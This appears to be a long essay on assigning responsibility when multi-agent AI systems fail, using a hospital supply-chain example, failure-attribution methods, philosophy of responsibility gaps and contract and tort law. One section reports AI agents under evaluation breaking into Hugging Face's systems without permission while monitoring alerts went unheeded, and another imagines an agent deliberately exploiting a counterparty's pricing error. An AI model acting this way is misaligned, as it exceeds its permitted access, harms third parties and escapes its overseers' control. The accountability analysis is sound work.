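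Analysing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90, so the hospital could afford to use such software on every failed order. It should treat the results as leads, because in the natural failures, 11.9% of the decisions that the check flagged as new errors were decisive, compared with 5.2% of unflagged decisions.

### Disagreement about the right answer

People do not always agree on the faulty step either. When Chen and colleagues' experts labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect. They settled the uncertain cases by discussing them.

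Researchers also define the faulty step differently. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, while Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch the error and missed it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to that agent.

Suppose the booking agent is meant to reject any request without a temperature. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the sales agent caused the vaccine to freeze by leaving the temperature out, but under Chen and colleagues' definition, the booking agent caused it by accepting the request. Both accounts are accurate, but they point to different companies.

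In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that several steps can qualify as decisive, and they follow the benchmark's convention of choosing the earliest. This convention does little harm when one developer is looking for a bug to fix. But if the hospital, the distributor and the freight company want to use the result to divide a loss, they need to agree on a definition of the decisive step before anything goes wrong.

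The choice of judge matters too. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested AI judges on the related question of whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. The best judge, which could run code and tests, agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's failures and produced plausible defences of the agent. A distributor that used a weak judge to analyse its own agent might therefore conclude in good faith that the hospital's order was to blame.

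### Replaying a run with one step changed

A more direct way to test a suspected step is to rerun the task without the error. The developer restores the system to its state just before that step, replaces the agent's output with a corrected version and lets the agents continue. If the order now succeeds, the error probably contributed to the failure.

One replay proves little, because agents can act differently each time. Suppose the hospital replays the vaccine order 20 times without changes, and the simulated vaccine freezes in 12 of them. It then adds the temperature to the sales agent's message and replays the order another 20 times, and the vaccine freezes once. The drop in the failure rate from 60% to 5% is good evidence that the missing temperature mattered. A single replay of the corrected order would have had a 40% chance of success even if the temperature made no difference.

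In Chen and colleagues' tests, replaying raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3% and hardly changed the share for agents. The gain was probably small because the software replayed only the steps it had already flagged as possible causes. Replaying can rule out a wrongly flagged step, but it can't help much if the step that caused the failure was never flagged.

Liao et al. and Deng et al. ask a language model to judge whether a correction would have prevented the failure, rather than replaying the run. This takes less compute and doesn't require a working copy of the system, but the model may wrongly predict what the other agents would have done.

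A full replay of the hospital's purchase would need all three companies' agents as they were on the day, including model versions the vendor may since have withdrawn. A partial replay is more realistic. The freight company could give its booking agent the recorded request to "keep the goods cold" 20 times and report how often it reserves a freezer truck. The distributor wouldn't have to share anything beyond the message it had already sent.

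### When no single step is decisive

Changing one step at a time can also give a misleading answer. Suppose the hospital needs 100 vials. The ordering agent adds 20% in case the week is busy, the sales agent adds 20% in case some vials break, and the booking agent adds 20% to fill the truck. The number that arrives is

**100 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 173**

The hospital's vaccine fridge overflows and the surplus spoils. Whether any one agent caused this depends on the size of the fridge.

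| | Fridge holds 150 vials | Fridge holds 140 vials |
|---|---|---|
| With all three margins | 173 arrive and it overflows | 173 arrive and it overflows |
| Without any one margin | 144 arrive and they fit | 144 arrive and it still overflows |
| Without any two margins | 120 arrive and they fit | 120 arrive and they fit |
| Causes under the "but for" test | All three agents | None of them |
| Shares under the Shapley value | One third each | One third each |

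Under the "but for" test, which courts also use, an agent caused the overflow if the fridge would not have overflowed without that agent's margin. With the larger fridge, every agent was a cause by this test, so the hospital could truthfully tell each company that its agent had caused the loss. With the smaller fridge, the agents did exactly the same thing, but each company could truthfully reply that the fridge would have overflowed anyway.

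The *Shapley value* is a method for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. The calculation adds the agents' margins one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. An agent's share is the fraction of orders in which its margin makes the fridge overflow. The last margin added always does this in the larger fridge, and the second always does in the smaller one. Each agent comes last in two of the six orders and second in two, so each agent's share is one third in both cases.

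The shares are equal because the margins are equal. Suppose the ordering agent adds 30% and the others add 10% each, so that 157 vials arrive at the smaller fridge. Without the ordering agent's margin, 121 vials would arrive and fit. Without just one of the other margins, 143 would arrive and still overflow the fridge. The "but for" test therefore identifies only the ordering agent, while the Shapley value gives it a two-thirds share and each of the others one sixth. I find the Shapley split more sensible, because the ordering agent's margin could not have caused the overflow alone.

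But the Shapley value measures contribution, and a company can contribute to a loss without doing anything wrong. If the supply contract required the distributor to add 20% for breakages, its agent's share would still be one third.

The result also depends on what counts as one agent. Suppose the fridge holds 150 vials and the distributor splits its sales agent into two agents that must both approve the margin. All four agents are now necessary for the overflow, so each gets a quarter. The distributor's total rises from a third to a half, although it sent the same order. Counting each company once would avoid this.

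The calculation also grows quickly with the number of agents, because it needs the outcome for every combination of margins. Three margins have 8 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so an investigator would have to estimate the shares from a sample of the combinations.

A high score on the Who&When or Who&When Pro benchmark does not show that a method would recognise a failure with no decisive step. Who&When marks one decisive step for each failure, and each run in Who&When Pro contains one planted error that was enough to cause the failure. Chen and colleagues' definition would probably select the sales agent for the smaller fridge, because its margin took the order past 140. The definition would have selected the booking agent if that agent had acted second.

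Preventing this failure is easier than dividing the loss afterwards. The order form could have separate fields for the number of vials needed and the margin already added. The sales agent would then receive "100 needed, 20 extra" instead of "120", and its software could block a second margin.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had logs of its own agents but took more than a week to learn that they were responsible.

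Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. It found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

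By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's forensic analysis covered about 17,600 automated actions. A victim can thus know much about what an attacker did without knowing whose agents carried out the attack. In this case, the evidence linking the agents to their principal was in the principal's own systems.

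OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month before that, another internal team had seen agents breaking rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the earlier observations were. People had lost information at a handoff, much as the sales agent lost the temperature.

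Software that searches the agents' logs for a decisive step would have missed this, because it can only choose among the agents' steps. Because 700 agents were involved, removing any one of them would probably not have prevented the attack. Staff might have prevented it by stopping the evaluation, although OpenAI could have restarted the evaluation later with the same weaknesses. The company also found that its training, before the evaluation began, may have rewarded some of the behaviour that contributed to the incident.

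OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and they could question staff.

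The investigators accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also lacked a small part of the relevant records. OpenAI had planned for two days, but it invited them back twice and gave them more data after they reported problems and gaps.

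OpenAI decided what the investigators could study. The scope ended on 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. The staff's decision on 27 June was therefore left to OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

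METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its findings. Its report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it cannot settle whether OpenAI's staff should have acted sooner.

OpenAI accepts in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though its technical report of the same day says "could have". The post adds that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in the company's response to early warnings contributed to it. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that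 seems to have applied on 27 June.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for every record of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible, but this did not settle what it owed or whether Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account of what happened.

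### Independent investigations

Soon after OpenAI's admission, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

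According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the same idea as replaying a run with one step changed, applied to the model's training.

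METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner, based on a narrower investigation. The August investigation was closer to the narrower kind, since it covered less than a week of the agents' activity in detail and left out the training incidents.

The company under investigation can refuse to admit investigators, which is an obvious weakness of the proposal. A legal duty to admit them would remove that choice, but companies might then record less or report fewer incidents. Public authorities already have some power to demand records. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. Such demands can produce evidence that no company would volunteer, but they are meant to establish whether someone broke the law and may not explain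 why the agents behaved as they did.

METR is unlikely to investigate the loss of 40 frozen vials, so the hospital has to arrange its own investigations. Its contract with the distributor could require both parties to preserve their logs as soon as either reports a failure, and could name an investigator whom neither can dismiss alone. The investigator should be free to examine people's decisions as well as the agents' messages, and to ask, for example, why nobody acted on an earlier complaint about frozen goods. The distributor would need to include the same terms in its agreement with the freight company. Otherwise, the investigator could trace the failure only as far as the message asking for a truck.

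## Moral responsibility when no person made the decision

Suppose a hospital's usual heart tablets are out of stock, so the distributor's AI sales agent offers an equivalent. The hospital's ordering agent accepts, and the freight company's booking agent arranges delivery for the next morning. The tablets are twice the usual strength. A nurse gives one to a patient, who collapses and nearly dies. All three companies share complete logs, and an investigator finds the message that led to the mistake. The patient's family still wants to know whose fault it was, but no person wrote or read that message.

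### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have had control, meaning they could have acted differently, and must have known the relevant facts. Many add that ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known those facts.

With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets these conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that a manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is. For example, a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay, might lose it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society treats that as an accident and shares the cost.

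Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common. Suppose the Mars vehicle drives itself, judges new ground by its own record of similar ground, and falls into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on images it had collected after landing. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so they cannot avoid making mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, a growing class of harms over which nobody had enough control to deserve blame. Having an expert check every decision would not solve this, because people often use these machines where no expert is available.

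Unlike the Mars vehicle, the model inside the hospital's ordering agent usually doesn't learn while it works. But the agent's actions depend on its notes and on what the sales agent writes, so its developer still can't predict a particular order. In Matthias's terms, programmers transfer part of their control to the machine's environment, which here includes other companies' agents.

Matthias's argument is weakest where he dismisses statistical predictions because they don't guarantee that a machine will work in a given case. The hospital could have known from the agent's error rate that some orders would go wrong, even though it could not have known that this one would. People can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as drunk drivers do.

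In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) quotes his view that killing people when nobody can be responsible for their deaths would "treat our enemy like vermin". Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, above all by killing fewer civilians, and that doing this might even require autonomous weapons. The patient's family might share Sparrow's feeling, since nobody was thinking about the patient when the agents chose the tablets.

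### Hands that belong to no person

Long before organisations used AI, they could cause harm for which no individual was to blame. In the *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, many people contribute to a harm but none of them did or knew enough to deserve the blame for it. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but no individual seemed seriously enough at fault to answer for the disaster.

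AI can increase the number of parties who contribute to an outcome. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes an automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data the system uses, and several public agencies. All of these parties are still people or organisations made up of people.

In the hospital's purchase, agents did the work that clerks used to do. A clerk could have asked why the tablets were different and later explained their reasoning. A clerk who noticed the problem and kept quiet would deserve some of the blame. The remaining human decisions were earlier and more general, and the people who made them never saw the order. Someone at the hospital allowed the agent to accept substitutes, someone at the distributor told the sales agent to offer them, and the developers decided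 how to train and test the agents.

### Four gaps after one wrong medicine

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several things, and that AI can leave a gap in each.

| Gap | What is missing | After the wrong tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The managers and developers can each say that they could not have foreseen this order |
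| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | The doctor can tell the patient what happened, but can't explain why the agent accepted these tablets |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their decisions to a public body that can question and judge them | A health committee questions the hospital's director, who refers it to a software firm that keeps the agent's design secret |
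| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and who are able and willing to do so | The hospital assumed that the distributor checked strengths, and the distributor assumed that the hospital did |

The gaps have different causes, so they need different remedies. Complete logs would help the doctor describe what happened, but they wouldn't provide any person's reason for choosing the tablets. The public accountability gap arises mainly if the hospital is a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this gap partly to outsourcing, and cite private contractors that could not or would not explain errors in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A public hospital could refuse to buy an agent unless the developer agreed to let inspectors examine the agent's design.

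The active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong. People may not realise that a duty is theirs, or may lack the training or motivation to carry it out. If the companies had agreed on who would compare tablet strengths, the patient might never have received the wrong dose. If the person with that job had neglected it, the family would have known whom to blame. Closing this gap therefore also reduces the culpability gap.

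Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on a legitimate excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. The law can sometimes require payment when nobody was at fault, but that does not close the other responsibility gaps.

### Responsibility for using the agent

The hospital's managers chose to use an agent whose individual decisions they couldn't predict, and they are responsible for that choice. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that the word "autonomous" hides such choices. Engineers use it for software that runs without a person directing each step, while philosophers following Kant use it for beings that can give themselves moral laws. When a company blames a failure on an agent's "autonomous behaviour", it draws attention away from the people who set the agent's permissions, designed its training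 and approved its use.

Königs illustrates the point with an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is to blame because she was negligent. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Königs doesn't rule out such cases, but he asks those who worry about gaps to specify them. He also sees little danger that gaps would encourage carelessness, since careless people would still deserve blame.

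If the hospital let its agent accept any substitute without a check, its managers were careless and there is no gap in responsibility. But suppose the hospital's agent had a rule to stop whenever the strength changed and had passed thousands of tests, and the distributor had tested its sales agent just as carefully. The sales agent then misread a product page and gave the old strength. In that case, each company took care with the agent it controlled, and the harm came from how the agents interacted.

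Königs's argument is less convincing here because he sets aside the problem of many hands. His engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone. One could still say the companies were careless to connect agents they hadn't tested together. That is persuasive for medicines, though it depends on what reasonable care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that standards of care exist for buildings and bridges, but that people still dispute how far they can be set for AI. Without a standard, the managers can't be sure they did enough, and the family will struggle to show that they didn't.

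The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people lose no responsibility by delegating to a machine. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) describes a version of Di Nucci's example in which managers let a machine divide a hospital's budget. The managers would have been responsible for dividing it themselves, so Di Nucci sees no reason to hold them less responsible for the machine's result. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the result is bad. This seems right if the managers took enough care. They still have to respond to the patient's injury, but a reasonable decision about 10,000 orders doesn't become unreasonable because one of them went wrong.

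### Taking responsibility in advance

Another proposal is for someone to accept responsibility before the agent starts work. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* rejects this idea but argues that people can make themselves *answerable* for the harm. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for systems they design, even when they aren't to blame for the harm. Nyholm and Lang make a similar case for medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect, though they want the people involved to accept some responsibility voluntarily.

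Answerability would suit the hospital. Before the agent places its first order, the chief pharmacist could promise to explain any serious error to the patient, apologise and make sure the hospital fixes the cause. The promise would narrow the moral accountability gap. It would also help with active responsibility by giving the pharmacist a strong reason to ask difficult questions before approving the agent.

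The promise would not make the pharmacist guilty of the error. If people could take on guilt by agreement, the hospital could pay someone to be guilty. The pharmacist also couldn't explain why the sales agent gave the wrong strength, so the distributor would need someone in the same role.

### Gaps that may not need closing

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In Danaher's summary of the argument, people are responsible for a harm if we can trace it to them. If we can't, and a machine is not a suitable target for blame, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on punishing somebody for the patient's injury. But the family could accept that nobody deserves punishment and still want an explanation, and the hospital would still need someone to prevent the next error.

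Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that responsibility gaps exist but consider some tolerable. Bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same from AI if it reduced the total risk and kept the risk to each person as low as possible. An ordering agent that made fewer errors overall but exposed patients with rare diseases to more of them could fail the second condition.

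Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a *tragic choice*, moral duties conflict and every option leaves something wrong, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. The person deciding may feel guilty and face blame whatever they choose. Letting a machine decide could spare people that distress, but they would gain the full benefit only if they didn't look for someone to hold responsible.

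Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the conflicting duties into account. He also warns that companies could falsely describe a choice as tragic to avoid responsibility, so he wants people to discuss openly whether to delegate the choice. If delegation causes serious unexpected harm, an insurance fund could compensate the victims.

The heart tablet case did not involve a tragic choice, because the prescription specified the right strength. Dividing 1,000 vials among hospitals that need 1,500 might involve one, but people would have to choose the rule for dividing them and would remain responsible for it. Danaher cites defenders of algorithms who argue that putting a trade-off into code makes it harder to ignore.

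### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails and responsibility is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident, even if they had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming them makes the system appear faultless.

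In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States shut off pumps that were cooling an overheating reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the emphasis on their errors hid the role of the people who designed and managed the plant.

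The same thing happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The investigators also cited the driver's failure to brake.

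Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine led to six known accidents involving massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The hospital could likewise wait for the investigator's findings before it names anyone.

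An agent-only system has no operator, so the blame may fall on someone outside it. Here the nearest person is the nurse, who gave the patient a tablet from the hospital's own stock. The next nearest may be a pharmacist listed in the hospital's registry as responsible for the ordering agent. The distributor can use the registry to find out whom to call, but being listed doesn't give the pharmacist control over the agent or knowledge of its orders. If the pharmacist sees only a monthly summary of 7,500 orders, the hospital has made the pharmacist a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

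The hospital can test such an appointment by asking what the pharmacist could have done to prevent the error. The pharmacist would need authority to pause the agent, access to its messages and enough time to read the important ones. Without these, more of the responsibility belongs to the managers who designed the role.

### Holding the agents responsible

According to a 1979 IBM slide, "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision (reproduced in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023). Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue similarly in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that nothing should have freedom of action unless it can respect other people's rights and face blame or punishment for violating them.

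Some philosophers are more willing to hold machines responsible. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) outlines how people might do so, and notes that we already fine corporations although they are unlikely to respond to blame as a person would. In Danaher's summary, Christian List also compares some AI systems to organised groups and would give those systems a form of moral and legal responsibility.

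But a fine influences a corporation because its owners lose money and its managers can change how it behaves. The ordering agent has no money of its own, so the hospital would pay any fine. The threat of a fine would deter the agent only if its developer had trained it to respond to such threats, and training it to check tablet strengths would be simpler. Tigard adds that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that is more intelligent than people.

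Deleting the agent would not be much of a punishment either. Danaher considers it safe to assume that today's machines don't suffer psychological distress. The hospital could also start an identical copy within minutes, while other hospitals kept running the same model with the same fault. It isn't clear what to delete, since the model, the agent's instructions and its notes may all have contributed to the error. The developer could retrain the model and update every copy, including those that never made the mistake. That might prevent further injuries, but it is more like a product recall than a punishment.

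Deleting the agent could also make it harder to hold people responsible. The hospital should keep the agent's instructions, its notes and a record of the model version, because the investigator may need them to find out whose decisions led to the error.

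## Who is bound and who pays under the law

A court can order a company to pay for a harm even if nobody deserves moral blame for it. When the hospital's ordering agent buys heart tablets of twice the usual strength, contract law determines whether the hospital must pay the distributor for them. The patient who took one has no contract with the distributor or the freight company, so a claim against either depends mainly on *tort* law, which covers wrongful harm whether or not the parties have a contract.

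### Contracts that nobody read

In the United States, a contract can be valid even if only software took part in making it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model state law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as it appears in Minnesota's *Automated Transactions*, lets the two sides' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The hospital therefore can't get out of an order for gloves just by showing that nobody in the purchasing office saw it. But under the section, ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and the usual rules on authority and mistakes still matter.

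Suppose the purchasing manager caps the ordering agent at 5,000 euros and it orders 6,000 euros' worth of gloves. A 2026 blog post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes how US agency law might apply. The hospital may have to honour the order if its own conduct gave the distributor good reason to think the agent had permission (*apparent authority*), or if it learns of the excess and keeps the gloves anyway (*ratification*). Showing the distributor a signed mandate that includes the cap protects the hospital, because the distributor then can't reasonably believe there is no limit.

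An agent may need permission from both its principal and the owner of a website it uses. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on this ground in March 2026, and Perplexity's appeal was pending when Frankfurt Kurnit wrote.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, also covers systems whose output can vary. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, companies can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an agent's action is attributed. Without an agreement, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the ordering agent, all of these point to the hospital, not the firm that built the agent.

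An optional article protects a party whose agent does something the party could not reasonably have expected. The other side can't rely on the action if it knew or should have known that the party could not have expected it. If the ordering agent asks for 400 vials for a ward that always buys 40, the distributor should see the problem in its own records. An order for 60 would probably stand. But the hospital can hardly say it expected no errors if its own tests show that its agent gets 0.5% of orders wrong.

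### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on trades that two programs had made with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin in 13 trades at about 250 times the market price.

Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that supplied most of the offers on its exchange, so offers ran low. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed that price as a fallback for times when the exchange supplied too few prices. The customers' accounts paid about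 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued in its defence that the trades were a mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it, but no person knew about these trades while they were happening.

Four of the five judges therefore examined what the programmer knew from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and that he meant to take advantage of the mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The majority accepted this finding, and B2C2 won. The majority also considered the customers mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the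 contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have applied the standard of a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances. Such a trader would have recognised an error at once, as Boonen did the next morning when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and did not think that traders who use them thereby accept every result of a malfunction.

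The majority's test suits a *deterministic* program, which always produces the same output from the same input. Boonen chose the fallback price and could explain why, but nobody chooses each price that a language model offers. That price may depend on the developer's training, the distributor's instructions and the hospital agent's last message, so it isn't clear whose knowledge a court should examine. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

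The test also works badly when an agent detects the other side's mistake. Suppose the sales agent offers a medicine at 2 euros a vial instead of 200, and the ordering agent writes in its log, "This is probably an error, so I should order before they correct it." No one at the hospital knew about the offer, so the distributor might lose under the majority's test. It would probably win under Mance's, because any experienced buyer would have recognised the error. The majority did consider what people learned while a program was running, so the distributor would have a stronger case if the hospital's staff had read similar entries for months and left the agent running.

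UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind, but left the question to judges. Companies can write their own protections into contracts without waiting for an answer. For example, the hospital and the distributor could agree that either may cancel an order within a day if its price is more than 50% above or below the previous order's. The majority in the Singapore case thought the traders had chosen not to bargain for a right of this kind.

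### The patient's claim against three companies

The heart tablets reached the patient because the sales agent gave the wrong strength, the ordering agent accepted it and the booking agent arranged the delivery. To win a *negligence* claim, the patient must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how a company chose its vendor, tested and monitored its agent, kept people involved and responded to incidents.

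This works well if the hospital let its agent accept any substitute without a check. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In the earlier example, a pharmacist's one-minute check cost 50 cents and prevented about 200 euros of expected harm per medicine order, so a hospital that skipped it would look careless.

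Negligence is harder to prove if each company tested its own agent carefully, because there is no settled standard for testing agents together. Such a standard may develop, and Frankfurt Kurnit warns that giving agents a degree of autonomy that seems reasonable now could later look negligent. The freight company would probably not be liable in any case, since its agent only arranged transport for the tablets the distributor wanted to send.

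An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer was careful. If a court treated the sales agent like a sales clerk, the patient would not have to prove that any of the distributor's managers did something wrong. A 2024 Canadian case offers some support for this approach. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. But it relied on the airline's responsibility for information on its website, so it did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee.

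The employer's rule transfers responsibility for a wrong that a person has committed. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so a court would first have to decide what counts as negligence by an agent. It could compare the sales agent with a careful clerk or with other companies' agents, and the two comparisons might give different answers.

The rule also covers only the company that the agent works for, and the distributor's agent doesn't work for the hospital. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, points out that the link between company and agent breaks when agents choose other companies' agents while they run, because nobody authorised that particular combination. If the sales agent got the tablet strength from another firm's product-data agent, the distributor could describe that firm as an independent contractor, and it would not normally have to pay for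 a contractor's negligence.

A developer may still be liable through agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a company that supplied software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. A patient could try a similar argument against the firm that built the ordering agent, though buying supplies is very different from rejecting job applicants.

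Under *product liability*, a manufacturer can be liable for defects anywhere in its product, and a company that made a defective part can also be liable. This fits the ordering agent on its own, which a software firm assembled from a language model, a harness and various tools. How far product liability covers software is still unsettled in the United States, since the courts developed the doctrine for physical goods.

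However, the sales agent is not a part of the ordering agent. Nobody assembled the two, and they had no connection until one sent the other a message. Srinivasan notes that the rules on components assume fixed parts that someone chose in advance. A court would have to decide whether a developer "assembled" a product when its agent selected the parts by itself. The patient could argue more simply that the ordering agent was defective because it accepted a different strength without stopping for approval.

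If several companies are liable for the same injury, *joint and several liability* lets the patient collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards the patient 300,000 euros against the hospital and the distributor, and the distributor is bankrupt. The hospital has to pay the whole 300,000 and can try to recover the distributor's share later. The patient doesn't have to work out how much each agent contributed.

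The patient must still prove that each of those companies is liable. Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without a record of what the agents exchanged, and without that record a court would also have no evidence for dividing the loss among the companies afterwards. Joint liability therefore helps the patient more when a defendant is bankrupt than when logs are missing.

### California's ban on one defence

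California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law was meant to block this defence before it succeeded in court, and the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which it had already done so.

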